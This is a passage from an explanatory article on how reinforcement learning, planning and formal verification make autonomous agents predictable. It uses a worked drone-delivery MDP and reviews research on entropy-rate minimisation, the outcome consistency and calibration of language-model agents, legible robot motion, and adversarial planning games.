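# Predictable Behaviour of Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty: Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Formal Verification

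## Agents, environments and policies: the basic model

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include warehouse robots, share-trading programs and delivery drones. The results of their actions can't be predicted exactly, because wheels slip, prices move and winds change. People who build these systems or live near them want to know in advance what the systems will do and, usually more importantly, what they won't do.

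Three disciplines study how autonomous agents behave under uncertainty. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a way of behaving by trial and error, planning computes one from a model of the surroundings, and formal verification proves what a given way of behaving can lead to. Neighbouring fields use different terms for the same things. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant. But the fields mostly use the same mathematical object, the Markov decision process, and most guarantees about an agent are, strictly speaking, guarantees about such a process.

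### The Markov decision process

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *transition probability*, written $P(s' \mid s,a)$, is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward*, $R(s,a)$, is a number that scores the step, with penalties as negative numbers. A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these with a starting state. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines the MDP without the reward and adds the reward function as an extension. This order makes sense because some questions about an agent, such as whether it ever crashes, don't involve reward.

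In a small example, a drone at a depot has to bring a parcel to a dock. It can take a narrow route straight to the dock between buildings, or a wide route that first brings it to a midpoint in open air. From there it tries to dock, and it tries again if a gust pushes it back. Each step gives a reward of −5, docking adds 100 and a crash subtracts 20. The numbers are made up and simple enough to work through by hand.

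| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Narrow | Docked | 0.95 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Depot | Narrow | Crashed | 0.05 | −20 − 5 = −25 |
| Depot | Wide | Midpoint | 1 | −5 |
| Midpoint | Attempt | Docked | 0.90 | 95 |
| Midpoint | Attempt | Midpoint | 0.09 | −5 |
| Midpoint | Attempt | Crashed | 0.01 | −25 |

The flight ends when the drone docks or crashes.

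"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. So the drone's tenth attempt from the midpoint is as likely to succeed as its first. That would be false for a real drone, whose battery runs down, so the modeller would have to add the battery level to the state. In principle this repair always works because, as Murphy points out, the state can include the entire history. But it increases the number of states. Ten battery levels turn four states into as many as forty, and every further feature multiplies the number again, a problem known as the "curse of dimensionality".

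A *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to the action it takes. A policy may use the whole history and may choose actions at random. A memoryless policy uses only the present state, and a deterministic one always picks the same action in a given state. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that memoryless policies suffice for maximising expected reward in an MDP. Every finite MDP also has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. The drone has a choice only at the depot, so it has just two policies worth considering, "narrow" and "wide".

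Fixing the policy removes every choice and leaves only chance. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls the result the induced Markov chain. This chain assigns a definite probability to every course of events, and only in this sense can an agent in an uncertain world be predictable. If the model is right, we can say how often flights under this policy crash, but not whether a particular flight will.

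Comparing policies requires a score for a whole run. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Murphy calculates, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the faster agent scores higher. The drone's flights all end, and the penalty of 5 per step already makes faster flights score higher, so we can use $\gamma = 1$ for the drone. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. Similarly, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

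### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities in the table represent one kind of uncertainty but not another. Badings and colleagues explain the difference with a car. If the car is accelerated repeatedly with the same force, it won't reach exactly the same speed each time, because of many small effects that nobody can measure well enough. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or chance in the environment itself. If the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, they also face *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that they can reduce by weighing the car. Badings and colleagues argue that without further information, the engineers have no good reason to treat the mass as random.

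The drone's crash probability of 0.05 involves both kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knew the crash rate exactly still couldn't tell whether the next narrow flight will crash. And if the 0.05 comes from two crashes in forty test flights, a true rate of 2% or 12% could easily have produced the same count. More test flights will reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but not the randomness of each flight. Robust MDPs model this mixture by letting the probabilities lie anywhere in a given set, and partially observable MDPs model agents that can't see the full state.

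Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model, however. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes of data points that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate when a second is added. The second feature lowers the aleatoric uncertainty but raises the epistemic uncertainty, because the same data now leave more of the larger space empty. A wind gauge would have the same effect for the drone. Gusts that the model had treated as chance would become measured wind speeds, each needing its own crash rate, and forty test flights spread over ten wind speeds leave only four for each. A risk is therefore "irreducible" only relative to a model. Badings and colleagues concede this when they use "irreducible" for whatever it is not realistic to find out, and allow that what counts as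 "realistic" may be a matter for philosophers.

### What the three disciplines take in and deliver

RL produces a policy from a reward signal and a real or simulated environment in which the agent can act. It doesn't need the transition probabilities. While learning, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that don't look best to find out what they do. Under the common $\epsilon$-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is a drawback where some actions are dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on components that block an agent's unsafe actions, states that RL on its own gives no safety guarantee during learning or afterwards. Even an agent that has stopped exploring and uses only its best current knowledge may choose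 an unsafe action.

A planner takes the MDP as input, including its probabilities and rewards, and computes a policy (or sometimes just a sequence of actions) without flying the drone. Murphy distinguishes a planner, which has an explicit model of the world, from a learner, which has only samples from it. If the agent always starts in the same state, a planner can save computation by choosing actions only for states the agent might reach. The quality of the result depends entirely on the model. If the model has the wrong crash rate, the planner will find the best policy for a drone with that crash rate, which may not be the best policy for the real one.

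Formal verification checks a model against a *specification*, a precise statement of what must or must not happen, and returns a verdict or a number. Specifications are typically written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about sequences of events. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of the branch that handles chance, gives examples such as "the mean time to failure is at least 200 hours". This branch began in the 1980s with randomised algorithms, whose correctness had proved hard to establish by other means. Since then, one analysis of the Bluetooth protocol has built models with more than $10^{10}$ states, and a check of a fault-tolerant circuit design has found a flaw in an earlier analysis of the same design. Verifiers traditionally check a system without improving it, but the survey describes a clear shift in recent years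 towards using the tools to find a policy that meets the specification, which makes verification hard to distinguish from planning.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

How does a planner find the best policy? Trying them all is hopeless for anything much bigger than the drone, since with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic memoryless policies. The way out is an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of its successors:

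$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation. $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return possible from state $s$, achieved by choosing the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. The equation breaks the problem of optimising over entire futures into a set of single-step problems.

The drone's optimal policy can be calculated by hand. A narrow flight has an expected return of $0.95 \times 95 + 0.05 \times (-25) = 89.0$. An attempt from the midpoint has an expected immediate reward of $0.90 \times 95 + 0.09 \times (-5) + 0.01 \times (-25) = 84.8$ and leaves the drone at the midpoint with probability 0.09. The midpoint's value therefore satisfies $V = 84.8 + 0.09V$, so $V = 84.8/0.91 \approx 93.2$. Reaching the midpoint gives a reward of $-5$, so the wide route has an expected return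 of about 88.2. This is less than 89.0, so "narrow" is the optimal policy.

Larger models have no such shortcut, so planners often use *value iteration* for them. The planner starts with a guess for every state, such as zero, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, uses the results as its new guesses, and repeats the sweep. For the wide route the successive estimates are −5, 79.8, 87.4, 88.1 and 88.2. When $\gamma$ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge on the true values. The drone has $\gamma = 1$, but its estimates still converge because an attempt from the midpoint leaves it there only 9% of the time, so each sweep reduces the error in the midpoint's value to 9% of its previous size. Once the estimates settle, the planner's policy is to choose, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum.

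The narrow route scores only slightly higher than the wide one, 89.0 to 88.2. If narrow flights crashed 5.7% of the time instead of 5%, the wide route would be better. Badings and colleagues warn that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, which people tend to estimate from limited data.

### Q-learning

Suppose now that nobody knows the table. *Q-learning* estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of each action when followed by optimal behaviour, directly from experience. After each step, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in $s'$, it applies this update:

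$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of this difference the update removes. Goodall and colleagues describe the method as a stochastic approximation of value iteration. It replaces value iteration's average over next states with a single observed next state. The data may come from any source, including old logs or an earlier policy.

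A convergence theorem guarantees that the estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls in a suitable way. If the learning rate stays constant, the agent's behaviour can continue to depend on recent chance outcomes. Suppose a drone has the correct values, 89.0 for the narrow route and 88.2 for the wide one, and keeps a learning rate of 0.1. One crash on the narrow route lowers that route's estimate to $89.0 + 0.1 \times (-25 - 89.0) = 77.6$, so the drone switches to the wide route. It would take nine successful narrow flights in a row to make the narrow route's estimate the higher one again, and the drone now takes that route only when it explores.

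A falling learning rate steadies the estimate by averaging over all returns so far, but the average needs a lot of data to separate the two routes. A narrow flight returns either 95 or −25, with a standard deviation of about 26, while the routes differ in expected return by only 0.8. Even if the value of "wide" were already certain, it would take about a thousand narrow flights, including about fifty crashes, to reduce the standard error of the estimate to the size of that difference. A simulator would avoid damage to the hardware, but it is itself a model, and someone has to specify its crash rate.

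### When a neural network represents the policy

All of this assumes a table with an entry for each state and action. A drone's camera can produce more distinct images than any table could hold. *Deep RL* replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. If the network represents the Q-function, training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of the bracketed term in the Q-learning update. The network may instead represent the policy itself, taking an observation as input and giving a probability for each action. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the weights of such a network in a direction that raises the expected return. The best-known early success of deep RL was the deep Q-network, or DQN, of 2015, which learned from screen images to play various Atari games better than humans.

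Updating one state's entry in a table leaves the other entries unchanged, but in a network the states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the outputs for others, including states the agent has never visited. Deep RL works only because this sharing lets experience carry over to new images, but the sharing also means that the convergence theorem no longer applies. Murphy describes a "deadly triad" of conditions that can make learning unstable when combined: an approximate value function, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Q-learning with a network combines all three. The standard demonstration of the instability uses a linear function with eight weights instead of a network. It has seven states and a reward of zero everywhere, so every state's true value is zero. The linear function can represent these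 values exactly, yet its weights grow without bound during learning.

Researchers have found remedies. DQN computes its targets with an older, frozen copy of the network, so that the targets don't shift with every update, and trains on random samples from a store of past experience. Policy gradient methods provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, though they can be slow. Murphy also reports a 2024 proof that value learning with a network converges if the network normalises its internal signals, has bounded final weights and is wide enough. This is real progress on whether training converges, but it doesn't show what the trained agent will do when given an image it has never seen. Nobody can read the agent's behaviour from the network's weights the way anyone can read the drone's from the two entries that matter in its table.

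### What the best-paid policy leaves out

If the model is right, the computation is exact, and the drone follows the optimal policy, how often does it crash?

Flights on the narrow route crash 5% of the time. On the wide route, the chance $x$ of eventually crashing from the midpoint satisfies $x = 0.01 + 0.09x$, so $x = 0.01/0.91$, or about 1.1%. The policy that takes the narrow route has the higher expected reward, but it crashes more than four times as often.

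The arithmetic is correct. Without the crash penalty, the narrow route leads by about 1.6 points, partly because it saves a step. With a penalty of 20 per crash, its extra crashes reduce that lead by only about 0.8. For a general crash penalty $c$, the narrow route is worth $90 - 0.05c$ and the wide one about $88.4 - 0.011c$, and the two are equal when $c$ is about 41. Raising the penalty from 40 to 42 therefore changes the drone's crash rate from one flight in twenty to about one in ninety. Neither crash rate appears in the reward function, and I doubt that many people asked to choose a crash penalty would feel sure whether it should be above or below 41.

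Raising the penalty for crashing makes the drone more careful, but the penalty is still added to the reward for deliveries, so a successful delivery can always offset some risk of crashing. Maximising expected reward, even perfectly and in a correct model, therefore does not guarantee any limit on that risk. Anyone who needs the crash rate to stay below 2% has to state that as a separate requirement and check the policy against it.

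## What makes behaviour predictable

People who ask for a predictable drone may want it to have a crash rate below 2%, take the same path every day, succeed every time, move the way bystanders expect, or warn its operator when a flight is likely to fail. Each request concerns a different feature of the probabilities that a policy gives to possible sequences of events, and a policy can satisfy one request while failing another.

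Researchers use "predictable" in at least five senses. Behaviour has *low entropy* if only a few courses of events are likely. It is *consistent* if repeated attempts at the same task end the same way, and *forecastable* if a person watching can tell what the agent will do next. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Behaviour is *bounded* if someone has proved a limit on what can happen, or on how likely it is.

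### Low entropy

The entropy of a random event measures how uncertain its result is. For results with probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, which gives 0 for a certain result and 1 for a fair coin. A flight on the narrow route docks with probability 0.95 and crashes with probability 0.05, so its entropy is 0.29 bits. A flight on the wide route has an entropy of 0.57 bits. By this measure the narrow route is more predictable, although the drone crashes on it more than four times as often. This happens because entropy treats uncertainty about a harmless delay the same as uncertainty about a crash. Of the wide route's 0.57 bits, 0.48 come from uncertainty about how many attempts the drone will need at the dock, and only 0.09 from uncertainty about whether it will crash.

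Ordinary RL gives an agent no incentive to keep entropy low, and some algorithms even reward random actions to encourage exploration. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add such an incentive. They work with the *entropy rate*, the average entropy per step over an endless run:

$$\bar h_\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} H(S_0, S_1, \dots, S_T)$$

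Here $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of the whole sequence. By the Markov property, uncertainty about the next state depends only on the present one. The entropy rate is therefore the long-run average of a quantity that belongs to single states, the *local entropy*:

$$\ell_\pi(s) = -\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s) \log P_\pi(s' \mid s)$$

where $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy $\pi$. RL has methods for optimising long-run averages of rewards, so it looks as if the local entropy could simply serve as a penalty. The snag is that a reward should depend only on the state and the action, while the local entropy also depends on how the policy randomises. Suppose the drone tosses a coin at the depot to choose its route. The local entropy there is 1.14 bits, of which the environment contributes 0.14 and the coin 1.

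Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a surrogate that leaves out the coin:

$$\sigma(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \log P(s' \mid s,a)$$

This is the entropy of the environment's response to one action, whatever the policy. Minimising it might seem to let a randomising policy off too lightly, but it doesn't, for three reasons that fit together. The surrogate, averaged over a policy's actions, never exceeds the local entropy. For a deterministic policy the two are equal, since there is no coin. And a standard theorem on average rewards guarantees that some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ minimises the surrogate's long-run average, $\bar\sigma$. So for every policy $\pi$,

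$$\bar h_{\hat\pi} = \bar\sigma_{\hat\pi} \le \bar\sigma_\pi \le \bar h_\pi$$

and $\hat\pi$ also has the lowest true entropy rate. Randomising never helps an agent to be predictable in this sense. The argument works in only one direction, however. Designers of a patrol robot that should be hard to anticipate can't use the same trick, because a policy that maximises the surrogate need not maximise the entropy rate.

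The agent then maximises its expected discounted reward minus $k\bar h_\pi$, where the weight $k$ sets how much reward it will give up for predictability. Because the surrogate depends on transition probabilities, the agent has to learn a model of its environment alongside its policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the error in the entropy estimate goes to zero as the learned model's error does. In their experiments, they estimate the entropy from the size of the model's prediction errors. This requires the errors to be normally distributed, which they concede is a strong assumption.

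They tested the method in a driving simulator that rewards speed and penalises collisions. They compared it with DQN and PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that their agents build on. Lower entropy means more predictable driving, and the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.

| Scenario and agent | Reward per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, DQN | 17.51 | 6.51 | −0.37 |
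| Highway, PPO | 18.88 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway, entropy penalty with $k = 0.1$ | 21.05 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway, entropy penalty with $k = 1$ | 20.89 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout, most predictable agent | 17.99 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| Roundabout, other agents | 22.53 to 29.26 | 2.65 to 3.09 | −0.23 to −0.55 |

On the highway, the penalised agents seemed to drive sensibly. They slowed down and stopped overtaking, and their episodes lasted longer, so they collected more reward in total but less per step. On the roundabout, the most predictable agent drove the fastest and earned much less than the others, though results varied widely between episodes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the agents learn to get through it as quickly as possible at a constant speed. I doubt that other road users, such as cyclists, would find this driving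 predictable.

Two grid-world tasks show the same tendency in a milder form. In one, a slippery part of the floor made the agent spin at random with probability 0.35. Ordinary PPO agents crossed it, while the penalised agents consistently took the dry path around it. In the other, pressing a switch slightly reduced the agent's reward but stopped the obstacles from moving, and the penalised agents learned to press it. An entropy penalty favours anything that removes variation from the agent's future, including acting carefully, shutting down the source of the variation or leaving quickly.

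The size of $k$ matters too. For a simulated four-legged robot, a weight of $k = 0.05$ lowered the entropy rate slightly, from 0.80 to 0.66, without reducing the reward. A weight of $k = 0.5$ lowered the entropy rate to −5.00 but cut the reward from 2,459 to 1,204.

Even the ranking of the drone's two routes depends on how entropy is measured. The narrow route is more predictable per flight. But if the drone makes one flight after another without a pause, the entropy rate is 0.29 bits per step on the narrow route and 0.27 on the wide one, because the wide route's first step is certain and lowers its average. If returning to the depot takes a step of its own, the rates become 0.14 and 0.18, and the narrow route is again more predictable.

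### The same outcome on repeated runs

A customer who asks an airline's software agent for the same refund five times should get the same answer each time. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency in language-model agents. These agents use a large language model to make decisions and call tools such as a web browser or a booking database. The researchers run each task several times and record the share $q$ of runs that succeed. The agent's *outcome consistency* is the average of $(2q - 1)^2$ over all tasks.

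A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts overall may solve the same 60% of tasks every time, which gives a score of 1, or have a 60% chance on every task, which gives a score near 0.04. The first kind of agent is far easier to manage, because its operators can find out which tasks not to give it.

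Over many flights, the drone's consistency is $(2 \times 0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.81$ on the narrow route and about 0.96 on the wide route, where 98.9% of flights dock. The wide route is therefore more consistent, even though its flights have twice the entropy. But consistency does not measure quality. A drone that crashed on 95% of its flights would also score 0.81, and an agent that wrongly cancels the customer's booking on every run gets the maximum score of 1.

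Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and they used the 165 in GAIA's validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, with actions such as refunds and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

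The models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero where possible. The remaining variation then comes from the system running the model, for example from rounding differences when a busy server groups calculations differently. Six of the models were reasoning models that don't let users set the temperature, so some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling. With only five runs, chance alone sometimes makes most of them agree, so an agent with exactly a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

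Outcome consistency was nevertheless low across all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on it. Over the two years of releases, overall reliability, a score that also covers robustness and calibration, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which may be because larger models know more ways to tackle a task. Agents also chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in varying order. Some models were *more* consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed them every time. (An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in the consistency calculation, which readers spotted, so older figures in circulation may be wrong.)

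Agents may not become predictable just because models improve. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent is perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Two agents with equal accuracy can also differ greatly in how manageable their failures are.

I find the reply convincing for difficult tasks but weaker for tasks that models have nearly mastered. The average of a set of squares is at least the square of the average, so an agent with overall accuracy $a$ has a consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The measure is therefore less independent of capability than the study suggests, and models will eventually become consistent on a fixed task as their accuracy improves. Even 99% accuracy, however,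 doesn't determine how much damage the other 1% of runs will do.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't offer the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that tries different approaches may handle unexpected obstacles better than one that follows a fixed sequence of actions, and that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration an agent needs to learn.

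### Behaviour that an observer can forecast

Entropy and consistency are defined without an observer, but research on robots that work beside people starts from one. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate two properties that earlier work had tended to treat as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

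The two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects the robot to keep some cost $C$ low, such as the length of its path $\xi$. The predictability score is $e^{-C(\xi)}$, so the cheapest path is the most predictable. To score legibility, the model applies Bayes' rule to the path so far and asks how probable each goal has become. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper on adjusting how clearly a robot's motion shows its intent, gives the usual formula:

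$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

This is the average probability the observer assigns to the true goal $g^*$, weighted by $f(t)$, which emphasises the early part of the motion.

Suppose the drone is flying to dock A, and dock B is right beside it. For simplicity, assume the observer considers only the lowest-cost way to complete the flight to each dock and starts with no preference between them. An extra cost of $d$, compared with flying directly to a dock, then multiplies that dock's probability by $e^{-d}$ before normalisation. If the drone flies straight at A, its path so far might add only 0.1 to the cost of reaching B, so the observer gives A a probability of just 52%. If it swings out early on the side away from B, the path might add 0.3 to the cost of reaching A and 1.8 to the cost of reaching B. The observer now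 gives A 82%, but the predictability score drops to 74% of its maximum.

Experiments with people supported the distinction. Dragan and Srinivasa found that some exaggeration helps convey intent, but too much confuses observers and makes them less confident about what the robot is doing. They therefore optimise legibility only among motions that stay reasonably predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives abrupt replanning and jitter as examples of motion that violates expectations even when the goal is obvious.

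Planning researchers have added a third term, *explicable*, and changed the meaning of *predictable*. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, which is roughly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by predictable. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan predictable if the steps so far leave little doubt about the rest. If several paths to the goal are equally short, each is explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the agent will take. Conversely, an odd first move may leave only one way to finish, so the agent is easy to predict from then on, even though the observer would not have expected the plan as a whole.

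All of these definitions depend on what the observer believes, and observers can be wrong or unsure. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) allow for this by including the hypothesis that the agent acts at random. Surprising behaviour makes this hypothesis more probable, and they define explicability as the total probability of the observer's other hypotheses. In their example, an office robot moves in a way that rules out fetching the mail. A manager who believes that it fetches only mail or coffee concludes that it is going for coffee, but one who thinks that it might also be emptying the bins, or be broken, learns much less.

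*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that a robot that plans for an audience needs a model of what the audience believes about it, including their mistaken beliefs. Assuming that people expect short paths may be enough for simple motion, but expectations differ widely between people for longer tasks. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will fit a particular observer.

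*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* measures predictability as the average log probability that a model of human expectations gives to each step of the motion. The negative of this average measures surprise. Over many runs, an observer's average surprise can't be lower than the entropy of the behaviour, and equals it only if the observer's probabilities are the true ones. On the narrow route, someone who knows that the crash rate is 5% has an average surprise of 0.29 bits per flight, while someone who believes it is 0.1% has an average of 0.50 bits. So low entropy makes good forecasts possible, but the observer still has to learn what the agent does.

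### Knowing when it will fail

An agent that sometimes fails is much more useful if it can tell its operator when. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for this ability alone. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100, then sorted the $N$ answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence and computed

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl| \bar y_b - \bar c_b \bigr|$$

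where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$. If an agent reports 90% confidence every time and is right 55% of the time, its calibration score is 0.65.

A drone's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping its operator predict which flights will crash. This happens if it reports 95% confidence for every narrow flight and 95% of those flights succeed. The study therefore also measures *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

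Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, though from a low level, but it stagnated on GAIA and worsened in some of the newest models. All the agents on τ-bench were overconfident. For most of them, discarding low-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random, and it worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

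Even a good score would be of limited use, because the agents rated their confidence after finishing the task. A low rating can prompt someone to check the work, but the agent may already have paid the refund. An operator who wants to stop bad actions needs a warning beforehand, and these results don't show that the agents could give one.

### Proved bounds, and how the senses come apart

A bound may cover every run, such as "the drone never enters the no-fly zone", or limit a probability, such as "at most 2% of flights crash". Behaviour can meet a bound without being regular in any other way. For example, a drone that chooses between two routes at random, taking the wide one 80% of the time, meets the 2% bound if the weighted average of the two routes' crash rates is at most 2%. A later section explains how to compute crash probabilities for larger models.

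| Policy | Entropy per flight (bits) | Outcome consistency | Crash probability | Below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always narrow | 0.29 | 0.81 | 5% | No |
| Always wide | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.1% | Yes |
| Wide 80% of the time, at random | 1.23 | 0.93 | 1.9% | Yes |

The random policy has more than four times the entropy of "always narrow", and a bystander at the depot can't tell which way the drone will go. But the random policy meets the crash requirement, which the most orderly policy in the table fails. I think the last two columns matter most to someone who lives under the flight path.

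The opposite case is a policy with no randomness that still behaves erratically. Suppose a neural network chooses the drone's route from a camera image. The same image always leads to the same route, but changing a few pixels switches the choice. Repeated tests on one stored image would show perfect regularity. In the air no two images are identical, so the drone would seem to choose at random. (How to prove that a network has no such flips is the subject of a later section.)

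Language-model agents have a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Most of the leading models coped well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Many of the same agents had recovered well from simulated tool failures. Running an agent repeatedly on identical input can't reveal this sensitivity to wording.

Averages also cannot replace a bound. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic in the remaining 1%. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability instead of calculating it because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for language-model agents, which tasks the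 agents will meet or what the conditions are.

### What each discipline can deliver

RL can lower an agent's entropy by penalising entropy, and can raise its consistency if designers reward that. But the evidence that training has succeeded is statistical and comes from the situations in which the agent was tested. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training converges to a *local* optimum of reward and entropy combined, but this does not establish how often the resulting agent crashes.

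Planning lets designers choose among these properties deliberately, because a planner can calculate a policy's entropy and success rate before anyone uses it. Planning is also the natural way to produce forecastable and legible behaviour, but this requires a model of the observer as well as one of the world. Errors in either model carry over into the plan.

Of the three disciplines, only formal verification delivers a bound, and the bound holds for the model. Verification can also supply a forecast, such as a crash probability of 1.1%. A forecast is calibrated if its stated confidence matches what happens, so none of the three disciplines can guarantee calibration by calculation alone. If a drone's model gives a 1.1% crash risk for each wide flight, that forecast is calibrated only if the probabilities in the model are right, which has to be checked with real flights.

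## Kinds of uncertainty and how planners handle them

The wide route's crash risk of 1.1% is calculated from exact probabilities, which nobody who flies real drones has. Planners can also use models that give a range for each probability, or that only list the possible outcomes of each action. The agent may also be unable to see which state it is in, which makes planning far harder than not knowing the exact probabilities does.

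### An adversary instead of chance

Suppose the engineers know that an attempt to dock can leave the drone docked, pushed back or crashed, but don't know how likely each outcome is. They can plan as if an opponent saw the drone's action and then picked the outcome. Planning becomes a two-player game, and a policy that wins it meets its requirement whichever of the possible outcomes occur.

For a requirement of the form "never enter a bad state", the algorithm works backwards from the set of bad states. It adds any state in which every available action has at least one possible outcome in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The opponent can force a failure from any state in the final set. In every other state, the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie outside the set, so it can stay safe for ever. The algorithm is very fast, with a running time proportional to the number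 of possible transitions. Shields use the same computation to decide which actions to block.

In this game, the drone can be sure of avoiding a crash only by staying on the ground. An attempt from the midpoint can end in a crash, so the midpoint belongs to the set. The depot does too, because the narrow route can end in a crash and the wide route leads to the midpoint. The result would be the same if only one flight in a billion crashed, because the model does not include probabilities. Game models suit hazards that an agent can rule out by its own choices, for example by keeping so far from another aircraft that no manoeuvre by the other pilot could cause a collision.

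If the behaviour of other agents is fixed, the modeller can include it in the transition probabilities and use an ordinary MDP instead of a game. Those probabilities change if the other agents are learning at the same time, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the cases where the reduction to an MDP fails.

Some requirements concern endless behaviour, such as "return to the depot again and again". For these, researchers give each state a whole number, called its priority. The agent wins an endless run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. If the depot has priority 0 and every other state has priority 1, the agent wins exactly when it keeps returning to the depot. Games with this winning condition are called *parity games*. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that any requirement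 in linear temporal logic can be translated automatically into a parity condition on an enlarged game. For decades, no one knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could solve parity games.

### Exact probabilities as a linear program

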